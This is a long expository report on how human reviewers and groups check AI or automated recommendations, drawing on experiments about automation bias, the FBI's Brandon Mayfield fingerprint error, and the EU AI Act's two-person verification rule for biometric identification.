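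Only 13 of the 92 groups qualified. They followed the tool in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the rest, but were not reliably more accurate. The lower rate fits poorly with the tiebreaker explanation, since groups that start out divided should need a tiebreaker more often. Perhaps people with opposing outlooks argue about the file for longer before they give up and turn to the tool.

Each group also judged two defendants who were identical except for race, and the more diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend. With 13 groups and one matched pair each, the average difference of 0.231 amounts to a net three groups doing so. Diversity was also confounded with group size, because a trio counted as diverse only if each member was at odds with both others, while a pair needed only one such conflict. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into these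 comparisons, and an organisation can't use them to decide how to choose a panel.

### Lay reviewers and a weak tool

Each group judged six cases, and the prediction was typically wrong in only two or three of them. Across all the groups, that gave roughly 240 chances to catch an error, which is a reasonable number, but the errors involved only 13 defendants. The statistical tests account for differences between groups of people, but not for the possibility that another 13 errors would have been easier or harder to spot. The random assignment was also slightly flawed, because 22 people who waited more than five minutes for teammates ended up working alone. This probably did not matter much, since participants in the two conditions performed about equally well in the practice cases.

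A more basic problem was that nothing in the case files could show participants that a prediction was wrong, because the outcome lay in the future. The teachers in Greece, by contrast, had the answers on the page, and the housing officers have the bank statement in the file. In a pilot study, people who judged the 30 cases without the tool were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A reviewer who tossed a coin would catch half of the tool's errors and reject half of its correct predictions. Much of the individuals' 47% catch rate may therefore have been luck, and the groups' lower rate of 32% may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses.

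The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a panel of experts would find a checkable mistake. It is better evidence about reviewers who must make uncertain judgements with little information, and in that situation discussion did not give groups knowledge that no member already had. Unlike the prison boards in Spain that see a risk score when deciding real cases, the participants were also anonymous strangers working for small bonuses, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers.

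The tool's weakness probably limited how far people trusted it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which people solving puzzles could consult a chatbot. Those who opened it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, compared with 53% for the people who judged defendants alone. Where single reviewers already follow nearly every error, a group has less room to do worse, and one sceptical member could help more.

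Harder tasks may not always make groups rely more on AI, though Chiang and colleagues suggest that difficulty may have done so here. In *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024), 128 pairs planned trips with an imperfect AI adviser and disagreed with it more when the task was more complex or uncertain. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment that varied the number of AI advisers, people's reliance on AI also depended on whether they were predicting reoffending, income or dating outcomes.

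Extra deference can be the right response when the tool is much more accurate than the reviewers. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that lay people nearly matched COMPAS on general reoffending in Broward County. They were right 62% to 64% of the time, and COMPAS 65%. For violent reoffending, which only 11% of defendants committed, people who received no feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. A group that deferred to COMPAS on violent reoffending would have made far fewer mistakes than one that relied on its own judgement. However, COMPAS was that accurate mostly because violent reoffending was rare. Predicting that nobody would reoffend violently would have been about as accurate, but would have missed every person who did.

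## Changing when the group sees the AI's answer, and adding a dissenter

The groups that judged defendants saw the computer's prediction before any member had formed a view. An organisation could instead have its reviewers judge or discuss the case before they see the AI's answer, or assign someone to argue against that answer. Researchers have tested several such changes, though many of their experiments involve people deciding alone.

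### Talking before or after the AI's answer

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, compared showing groups the AI's answer at two different points. Master's students in Milan solved 19 logic puzzles with a mock AI whose answers the researchers had written in advance. It was right on 13 puzzles, including the first nine, so the students had time to start trusting it before it made a mistake.

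Everyone first spent a minute alone on each puzzle and entered a private answer. Some teams of four then talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the AI's, and had one more minute to settle on a final answer. Other teams saw the AI's answer before they talked and had two minutes to discuss it. Another 22 students worked alone and also had two minutes with the AI's answer.

The teams that saw the AI's answer first got 79% of the puzzles right, the teams that talked first got 75%, and the individuals got 69%. None of the three did significantly better than the AI alone, which got 68%.

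The two kinds of team differed by less than one puzzle per team. Natali and colleagues report six teams, but their error totals imply seven, of which three saw the AI's answer first and four talked first. With so few teams, one quick student could account for the difference. The teams that talked first also started from weaker private answers, which were right 50% of the time when combined and weighted by confidence, compared with 58% for the other teams. They therefore improved slightly more.

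The procedures also seem to have affected how teams used the advice. Teams that talked before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. People may become attached to an answer they have just agreed on. Natali and colleagues suspect groupthink, but also note that these teams had only half as long to weigh the AI's advice.

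The measure may exaggerate the contrast. For teams that talked first, the researchers compared the final answer with the one the team had agreed on before seeing the AI's. For the other teams, they had to use the members' combined private answers. If one of these other teams gave up a right answer during discussion, and the AI's answer to that puzzle was wrong, the change counted as automation bias, whatever had caused it.

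In both kinds of team, every member committed to a private answer before seeing the AI's, a safeguard the groups judging defendants lacked. The Milan study therefore tests when to hold the discussion, and can't show whether private first judgements help.

### Committing to an answer first

Studies of people working alone come closer to answering that. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a one-step workflow, in which people see the AI's suggestion immediately, from a two-step workflow, in which they must submit a decision before seeing it.

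Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial of both orders with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its advice. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who had the AI from the start scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference.

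The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so doctors who stuck to their own answers usually did worse as a result. With a less accurate AI, doing so might have helped. The trial measured overall quality and did not separate the cases in which the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether answering first helps doctors catch more of the AI's errors.

It did reveal a problem with the two-step order. Doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI's analysis appeared to shift towards those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. An organisation that wants two independent judgements has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI, as well as the AI's answer from the reviewer.

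Reading other evidence first may offer some protection against the AI's influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of product reviews, the summaries swayed people most when they came first and were negative. They had much less influence on people who had already read customers' own reviews. The stronger effect of negative summaries resembles the Greek teachers' extra deference to harsh marks supposedly from an AI.

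### Keeping the AI's answer hidden

Reviewers can also judge without seeing the AI's answer, much as some fingerprint examiners check a colleague's match blind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a form of arbitration in which one person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

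The researchers simulated this procedure rather than running it live. They used data from ten earlier experiments, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and paired up people who had judged the same case without AI advice. In all ten datasets, the simulated procedure was more accurate than people who had received the advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

The procedure was more accurate overall because it rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, even though it caught fewer of the AI's errors. Compared with people who received advice, it reached the right answer about 10 percentage points more often when the AI was right and about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. In 1,000 cases at that accuracy, the procedure would wrongly reject about 80 fewer of the AI's correct answers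 and let through about 27 more of its errors.

With the AI as one of three voters, both people have to vote against it to overrule it. If two housing officers each caught 40% of errors and judged independently, together they would catch only 16% under this rule, though they would wrongly reject just 1% of correct recommendations.

Berger and colleagues' data show the same pattern. When the first person was right to disagree with the AI, the second person backed them only 47% of the time. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice kept their answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. But they also resisted good advice, adopting it in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. In the same situation, the simulated tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time.

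A real tiebreaker might catch more errors than the simulated ones, who didn't know they were settling a disagreement and so had no reason to look harder. The procedure also takes more labour, since 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person. The best reviewers seem to be most useful in that second role. When a weak first reader had a strong tiebreaker, the result was 17 points more accurate than when the weak reader took the AI's advice.

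### A devil's advocate

If reviewers will see the AI's answer, someone can at least argue against it. Organisations sometimes appoint a member as devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. But people tend to be unconvincing when they don't believe their own objections, and they may worry about how colleagues will treat them afterwards. Chiang and colleagues gave the role to a language model in a 2024 experiment, in which 350 people in 120 online groups again predicted whether defendants would reoffend.

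Each member first made a private prediction and then saw the prediction of an AI built for the experiment, called RiskComp. After a discussion, the members voted again and the majority decided. Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four designs, which differed in what the advocate challenged and how:

| | Challenges the AI's prediction | Challenges the group's initial majority |
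|---|---|---|
| Posts three critical questions at the start | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Replies to members during the discussion | More accurate decisions | No significant effect |

The table shows effects on accuracy compared with groups that had no advocate. The only improvement was small (0.135 of a standard deviation) and only just significant (p = 0.047). A standard correction for testing four designs would raise the p-value to about 0.19.

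None of the designs significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, even though the challenges to the AI were mainly meant to reduce over-reliance. There was only weak evidence of other effects on reliance. For example, groups that saw the opening questions about the AI's prediction were slightly more likely to follow it when it was right, though one might expect a challenge to have the opposite effect. This difference could have been due to chance.

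The improvement also came mainly from cases where groups had less need to overrule RiskComp. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained it without Black defendants who had few prior crimes, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. Groups most needed to overrule it on these defendants, but the advocate made no reliable difference there. One advocate asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. It was, but the group had no information that could have settled the question.

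The advocates assigned to challenge the AI opposed its prediction whether it was right or wrong, so an objection was not evidence that the prediction was wrong. It could help only by getting people to think harder about the file. Groups with the interactive version did have much longer discussions, and the advocates sometimes corrected a misreading, such as by reminding a group that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile. But they also sometimes repeated themselves or asked about facts not in the file, and some participants began to ignore them. The advocates ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, which might argue better.

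People in the most accurate groups liked the process least. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate, and rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition rated theirs. An organisation that used a staff survey to choose between these designs might drop the only one that improved decisions.

### A colleague's opinion

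An objection from a colleague who has judged the case independently should carry more information than one from someone who always objects. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested how people use such independent opinions. Participants decided whether long film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw the verdict of another worker who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

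Seeing these workers' verdicts reduced over-reliance by about 12 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 6, even when the workers usually agreed with the AI. Both effects tended to be larger when the workers disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy did not change significantly in any version, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so participants had more chances to reject good advice than to catch bad advice. Participants also took longer when the workers often disagreed with the AI.

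Participants seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to distrust the AI without working out who was right. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant with no second opinion would follow the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. If a worker who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it on that review, those figures would fall to 67% and 55%. The disagreement would therefore make participants less likely to follow correct advice by almost as much as it would for incorrect advice.

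The workers' verdicts came without reasons, so participants had little to help them decide between the two. A colleague who could point to a sentence in the review, or to a bank statement in a housing file, might help more. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues described the same opinions as coming from another AI, which made no significant difference.

They then let people choose when to see a second opinion. Only about a third of participants asked for one. Across everyone who had the option, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly, so offering second opinions on request did not help overall.

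The results looked better for the 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. The researchers matched each of them with a similar person who couldn't request a second opinion. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant increase in under-reliance. But people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in ways the matching didn't account for. The 31 people also asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of reviews) than when it was right (47%).

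### When several advisers agree

Reviewers often see several opinions at once, and unanimous ones are hard to resist. *More Isn't Always Better* describes experiments in which people made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They recorded an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Because the advisers were AIs and one person made each decision, the experiments show how a reviewer reacts to agreement among advisers, not how a human group behaves.

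The advisers were simple statistical models, each of which was right on 70% of the cases. With three of them, the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer to match the majority was:

| Task | Majority right, all three agree | Majority right, one dissents | Majority wrong, all three agree | Majority wrong, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
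| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A unanimous panel led people to abandon correct answers about twice as often as a divided panel did. A single dissenter prevented many of these changes, but also made people less willing to adopt the majority's view when it was right.

Some of the extra trust in unanimous panels was reasonable, because the panels were more accurate when they agreed. Whether the three models agreed also depended on the case, not on random assignment, so the cases on which they agreed may differ from the rest in other ways.

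With five advisers, the benefit of a dissenter is less clear. One dissenter significantly reduced how often people switched to the majority's answer in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. In the reoffending task, the dissenter made people reject more good advice but did not clearly help them resist bad advice. People who started with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority view 68% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 35% of the time when one adviser dissented. When people started with a correct answer and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with a unanimous panel and 50% of the time with a dissenter, which is not a significant difference.

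When the five advisers split three to two, their disagreement reduced people's confidence on two of the tasks and left them no more accurate than before they saw any advice. Overall, people with three advisers did somewhat better than people with one on the income and dating tasks, but having five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over having one.

### What each change buys and costs

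Berger and colleagues use a distinction from signal detection theory that helps to compare these procedures. People can become better at telling good advice from bad, or they can become more or less willing to accept all advice, good or bad, as the groups that judged defendants did. Only the first change can raise the catch rate without making people reject more good advice.

Most of these changes seem to have affected how willing people were to follow the AI's advice. Talking before seeing the AI's answer made the Milan teams less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Dissent within a panel of three AI advisers had the same effect on the people the panel advised.

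For two of the procedures, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how many more correct recommendations would be rejected for each extra error caught. The housing office has 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If the changes that Lu and colleagues measured with film reviews carried over, showing each officer a colleague's verdict would catch about six more errors and reject about 58 more correct recommendations, or roughly ten for each extra error caught. That ratio is close to the one for letting any one of three officers stop a case instead of taking a majority vote.

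Hiding the AI's answer and bringing in a second person to settle disagreements would have the opposite effect. If Berger and colleagues' results carried over, the office would reject about 99 fewer correct recommendations than an officer who sees the AI's advice, but it would miss about six more errors. This would suit an office whose staff reject too much good advice, but not one whose main worry is wrongly refusing a family housing.

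Only two of the changes may have improved discrimination between good and bad advice. The interactive devil's advocate raised accuracy without a significant increase in rejected good advice, but this result would not be significant after correction for multiple tests. Second opinions may have done the same for people who chose to ask for them, but that evidence comes from 31 matched pairs, and the gain in accuracy was not significant.

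## The Mayfield fingerprint error

In March 2004, an FBI computer search returned Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible match for a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Two FBI examiners and their unit chief concluded that the print was his, and an independent expert whom a judge appointed two months later agreed. All four were wrong, and Mayfield spent two weeks in custody. The print came from an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

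*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reconstructs the error from interviews with about 70 people and thousands of pages of documents. It follows a wrong match over two months, as one expert after another reviewed it and a foreign police force objected.

The search system, IAFIS, was simpler than modern AI. An examiner marked features on a crime-scene print, and the computer ranked the prints on file by how similar their features were. It returned up to 20 candidates, and an examiner decided whether any matched.

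### Who knew what

Spanish police found the print on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched for it on 15 March and began working through the candidates the next day. Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, was fourth on a list of 20. Once Green decided that Mayfield's print matched, he stopped comparing the other candidates, as was normal in his unit.

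| Reviewer | What he already knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, first examiner | The computer's ranking, but no other person's conclusion | Compared the prints and declared a match |
| John Massey, verifier | A colleague had declared a match | Confirmed it, leaving no record of his reasons |
| Michael Wieners, unit chief | Both colleagues' conclusions | Agreed without a full examination |
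| Kenneth Moses, court's expert | The FBI had declared a match | Compared the prints and agreed |

Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints, though neither had an official role. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other noticed several differences and may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. The report went out on 20 March and did not mention their doubts. Another unit chief carried out what the laboratory called a peer review, but he checked only the report's format and required contents.

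At least six people in the laboratory had looked at the prints or the report, but only Green and Massey had the job of comparing the prints in full. The FBI nevertheless told the court in a later affidavit that both Massey and Wieners had verified a "100% identification".

### How the match grew

Fingerprint examiners look for points, the places where a ridge in the skin ends or splits in two. Green charted 15 points that the Madrid print seemed to share with Mayfield's left index finger. Other FBI examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. The ten lay in similar positions on both men's fingers, with similar numbers of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no systematic research on how rare this is, but no published example of lookalike prints had more than eight or nine such points.

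The prints were similar, but Green made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's by changing how he had marked it. Before he saw Mayfield's print, he had marked seven points on the Madrid print for the computer search. Afterwards, he changed five of them. He decided that three ridge splits were endings and that one ending was a split, and he moved another ending by one ridge. When investigators compared the Madrid print with Daoud's finger, they found that Green's original markings were right for four of those five points.

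He also charted five points that did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous places in the Madrid print that seemed to be points only because Mayfield's print had points there. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The error resembles the anchoring in earlier experiments, except that the suggested answer changed how an expert read the evidence as well as his conclusion.

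A numerical safeguard failed for the same reason. The laboratory required a supervisor's written approval for any match based on fewer than 12 points, but Green had 15 and didn't need it. Requiring approval might not have helped, because the supervisor would probably have been Wieners.

The examiners also had to explain why the upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger. They decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person. But the pressure was the same in both parts, and the ridges continued across the gap between them, which suggested a single touch. Wieners told investigators that this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation.

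Some of the supporting evidence was even weaker. Wieners found a pair of tiny dots between two ridges very persuasive, but the dots appeared in only one of Mayfield's prints on file and were missing from another impression of the same finger taken the same day. None of the tiny details the FBI used to support the match corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger.

### Why a large database produces lookalikes

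How detectives find a suspect affects the risk of a false match. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one fingerprint in 100 million is similar enough to a particular blurred print to fool an examiner. If detectives find an innocent suspect through other evidence and compare all ten fingers, the chance that one of them would fool the examiner is about one in ten million.

The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people, or roughly 470 million fingers. At the same rate, they would contain 4.7 lookalikes on average, with about a 99% chance of at least one. The computer ranks prints by similarity, so it would put those lookalikes near the top of the list. The same problem arises with face matching.

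The danger is greatest when the right person is not in the database. Daoud was not in the FBI's database, so every candidate on Green's list was wrong. A larger database is more likely to include the right person, but when that person is missing, it also contains more similar prints. By 2011 the FBI's criminal file alone covered more than 67 million people.

Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified examiners, told investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one involving candidates from computer searches. That fits the arithmetic, but it is not an error rate, because he did not say how many correct identifications came from such searches.

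The order of the list can matter too. In an experiment published in 2012, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave working examiners candidate lists and varied the position of the true match. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match appeared further down. An examiner who stops at the first convincing candidate, as Green did, never sees whether a later one fits better. In Mayfield's case, though, Green would not have found the right man by checking the rest of the list.

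### How the FBI answered the Spanish police

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Green and Wieners looked again and kept their conclusion. Two days later, the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, although it had not yet found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed.

Wieners flew to Madrid the following week with new charts that included more of the tiny details. He told investigators that he had gone to explain the FBI's position and had not expected the Spanish examiners to give a presentation, but they did. They had found eight points in common with Mayfield but also several differences, including the upper left of the print, and Wieners had an explanation for each difference.

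The two sides left with different ideas of what they had settled. FBI participants thought that most of the Spanish examiners were impressed and would come to agree with them, but an FBI memorandum written the next day reported that all the Spanish personnel "seemed satisfied". Two Spanish officials later said that nobody had agreed with the FBI and that they had promised only to look again.

The court then got the same impression. The affidavit supporting Mayfield's arrest on 6 May disclosed that the two laboratories' preliminary findings had differed and that the Spanish analysis was continuing, but it added that the Spanish police were believed to have "felt satisfied" with the FBI's identification. On 17 May, the judge said his only information was that the Spanish had agreed with the FBI after consulting it.

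Meanwhile, the director of the Spanish laboratory had assigned three teams to re-examine the print. They found differences from Mayfield's fingerprint that they could not reconcile. On 19 May, the day Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched it to Daoud. The judge released Mayfield to home detention the next day.

FBI examiners could not agree on whose print it was, even with Daoud's prints available for comparison. After working through the night of 23 May, four of them declared the print of no value for identification, and the FBI withdrew its match. In June, the FBI identified Daoud as the source.

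### What the investigation established

The evidence is strongest on how the examiners misread the print, because investigators could compare the markings Green made before and after he saw Mayfield's print with the print of Daoud, whose finger had left the one they misread. Investigators could also rule out the FBI's first public explanation, given in its *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* (2004), that the image was of substandard quality. Outside experts who advised the Inspector General said the same digital image was good enough to identify Daoud.

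The laboratory's reasons for not reconsidering were harder to establish. The examiners did not know that Mayfield was Muslim when they made the match. By the time the Spanish objected, they knew this and also that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The Inspector General thought it likely that this knowledge made them less willing to revisit the match, but gave more weight to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the computer search had returned someone without that background.

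Investigators could not establish that the verifier, Massey, agreed because he knew a colleague had already declared a match. Several members of an expert panel convened by the FBI believed that this knowledge had tainted the later examinations. But Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes. He had also waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, which suggested that he had taken the job seriously.

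The Inspector General also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who did not work for the FBI, had made the same mistake. This is good evidence that the error could happen without pressure from colleagues, but much weaker evidence that knowing the earlier conclusion did no harm, because Moses knew it too. In a later talk, he described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners said that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review.

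The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion and still rejected the match, so knowing an earlier conclusion does not always lead reviewers to agree with it. The Spanish examiners worked for a different organisation, which may have made it easier to object, but one case is not enough to tell whether that was the reason.

Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General suggested that examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that verification may have been catching very little.

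### What blind verification might catch

Verification is informed if the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion, and blind if not. The FBI's manual described even informed verification as an "independent" application of its method, but informed verification would not count as independent review in this report's sense.

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, summarises an FBI-supported study by Ulery and colleagues that tested how accurate examiners are and what a blind second examination would add. Examiners compared prints of varying quality, chosen to resemble the results of searching a database of more than 58 million people. Their accuracy was 99.8% for identifications and 85% for exclusions (decisions that two prints come from different people).

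The researchers then checked the errors against other participants' judgments of the same pairs of prints and found that those participants would have caught every false identification and most of the false exclusions. None of them had relied on a colleague's answer, so the comparison resembles blind verification.

This is encouraging, but the perfect score rests on few errors because false identifications were so rare. The study also tested only the main decisions in an examination, not the whole process. Blind verification might have failed in Mayfield's case too, because the Madrid print was unusually similar to his and would have looked so even to an examiner who didn't know a colleague's conclusion.

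### What the FBI changed

By 2011, the FBI required examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they looked at any suspect's print. If they noticed a new feature during the comparison, they had to mark it on a separate photograph. Green could still have changed his mind about five points under these rules, but the verifier would have had a record to question.

The laboratory also introduced blind verification. According to the Inspector General's 2011 review, it applied mainly when an examiner had identified, excluded or reached an inconclusive result on just one print in a case. A single identification needed both an ordinary and a blind verification. Other identifications needed only the ordinary kind, in which the verifier received the first examiner's notes and knew which finger to look at.

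Supervisors chose the blind verifier from a different team and supplied unmarked photographs, because images from the search screen would have revealed that the computer had proposed the match. Blind verification also covered exclusions and inconclusive results, so a verifier could not assume that a colleague had found a match. Examiners told investigators that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion from the materials they received.

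An internal review team had proposed a tougher test, in which up to 10% of blind verification packages would contain difficult prints that did not match. These seeded errors would have let the laboratory directly measure how often its verifiers caught mistakes. Staff tried to prepare realistic decoys but found the work difficult and slow, and the laboratory chose the single-print rule instead.

Most exclusions still needed no verification, even though the accuracy study had found far more errors among exclusions than among identifications. The rule makes sense if accusing the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one, but it leaves most missed matches unchecked.

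The laboratory also kept discussion as the first step in resolving disputes. The Inspector General had worried that one examiner might talk the other into agreeing, and had recommended a full examination by new examiners. Under the revised rules, the two examiners still exchanged notes and tried to agree, but they had to record the dispute, and any resulting identification needed blind verification. All the examiners interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few disagreements and said they felt free to object.

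To look for similar mistakes, the laboratory blindly rechecked 174 identifications from 1999 to 2004, each based on one print from a computer search. It found no errors. That makes a high error rate unlikely, but if 0.2% of identifications were wrong, as in the accuracy study, a sample of 174 would contain only about a third of an error on average. The recheck was too small to show whether the original verifiers had been catching mistakes or had very few to catch.

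## The European rule that two people must confirm an AI identification

After the Mayfield case, the FBI's laboratory set its own rules for when a second examiner had to confirm a match. The European Union has put a similar requirement into law. Article 14(5) of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, forbids organisations from acting on an identification by certain biometric systems until at least two people have confirmed it.

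### What the article requires

The rule covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. It does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may take "no action or decision" based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The supplier must either build this check into the system or specify it for the organisation to carry out. Under Article 12, the system's logs must identify the people who verified each result.

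The rule requires confirmation only when the system finds a match, so nobody has to review the cases where it finds none. Either of the two people can stop a match by refusing to confirm it, just as any one officer could stop a case in the housing office.

The article does not cover disagreements, however. If the first person confirms a match and the second rejects it, nothing in the wording stops the organisation from asking a third person. If the third person confirms the match, two people have confirmed it, and the rule would work like a majority vote.

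The two-person requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state can therefore exempt its police by law, but they are not exempt automatically.

The rule, Article 14(5), does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The Omnibus delayed the rule without changing its wording. Remote biometric identification is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, and the rules on Annex III systems will now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

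### What "separately" means

The article does not define "separately". It could mean only that each person must compare the images, so that one can't just countersign the other's decision. Or it could mean that the second person must not know what the first concluded. The informed verification that failed in the Mayfield case might satisfy the first reading but not the second.

The stricter reading fits the article's purpose, since the article elsewhere requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A second check reduces that bias less if the checker can see that a colleague has already confirmed the machine's identification.

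The Act's preamble gives more support to the looser reading. Recital 73 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It states that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. It does not mention hiding one person's answer from the other. The European Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits the word "separately".

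The safest reading is that the law requires two checks but may not require a blind one. An organisation can still choose to make the second check blind, as the FBI's laboratory did for some fingerprints. Even then, the review would probably not be strictly independent, because people asked to verify an identification know that the system has made one.

### How well people check a face match

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on checking the results of a database search. Software compared each passport applicant's photo with more than a million Australian passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or decide it was not there.

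Passport officers who did this as part of their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They chose wrong faces less often than the other groups but missed about as many true matches. Reducing wrong choices is the more useful improvement for a rule meant to prevent false identifications.

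The task was hard because the photos of the same person were often taken many years apart and the software had filled the lists with lookalikes. But the officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to their years of service, so an organisation can't assume that experienced staff are competent. It would have to test two people to know whether they have the "necessary competence".

Verifiers also know what the system has concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much such knowledge affects people's judgements. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, who rated how confident they were that each of 12 difficult pairs of photos showed the same person. Some saw only the photos. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. The researchers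 had actually assigned the labels so that each pair carried each label equally often.

| Label | Said "same" when the people were different | Said "same" when it was one person |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how readily volunteers answered "same", whether that answer was right or wrong, but did not detectably change how well they could tell the faces apart.

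Labels from a human influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone. This affects how to read "separately" in the rule, because a second verifier who sees a colleague's confirmation may be influenced further toward the system's answer. Howard and colleagues did not show anyone both labels at once, so the size of this added influence is unknown.

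### What a second verifier could add

The figures for the "same person" label allow a rough estimate of what the European rule might achieve. One volunteer who saw that label caught 75% of false matches and wrongly rejected 28% of true ones. The table shows what would happen if an organisation used more people who performed the same way.

| Who checks | False matches caught | True matches rejected |
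|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 28% |
| Two people, both must confirm, independent | 94% | 48% |
| Two people, both must confirm, thinking as one in half of cases | 84% | 38% |
| Three independent people, any two confirmations are enough | 84% | 19% |

If the two people judged independently, the rule would cut the share of false matches that get through from 25 in 100 to about six, but it would also reject nearly half of the true matches. Asking a third person to settle disagreements would recover many of those true matches, but it would let through about 16 in 100 false ones.

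Trained examiners should do better than these volunteers, but a real false match may be harder to spot than the pairs in the experiment. Howard and colleagues note that people and algorithms may go wrong on the same facial features, which would make some of the software's errors hard for any human to detect.

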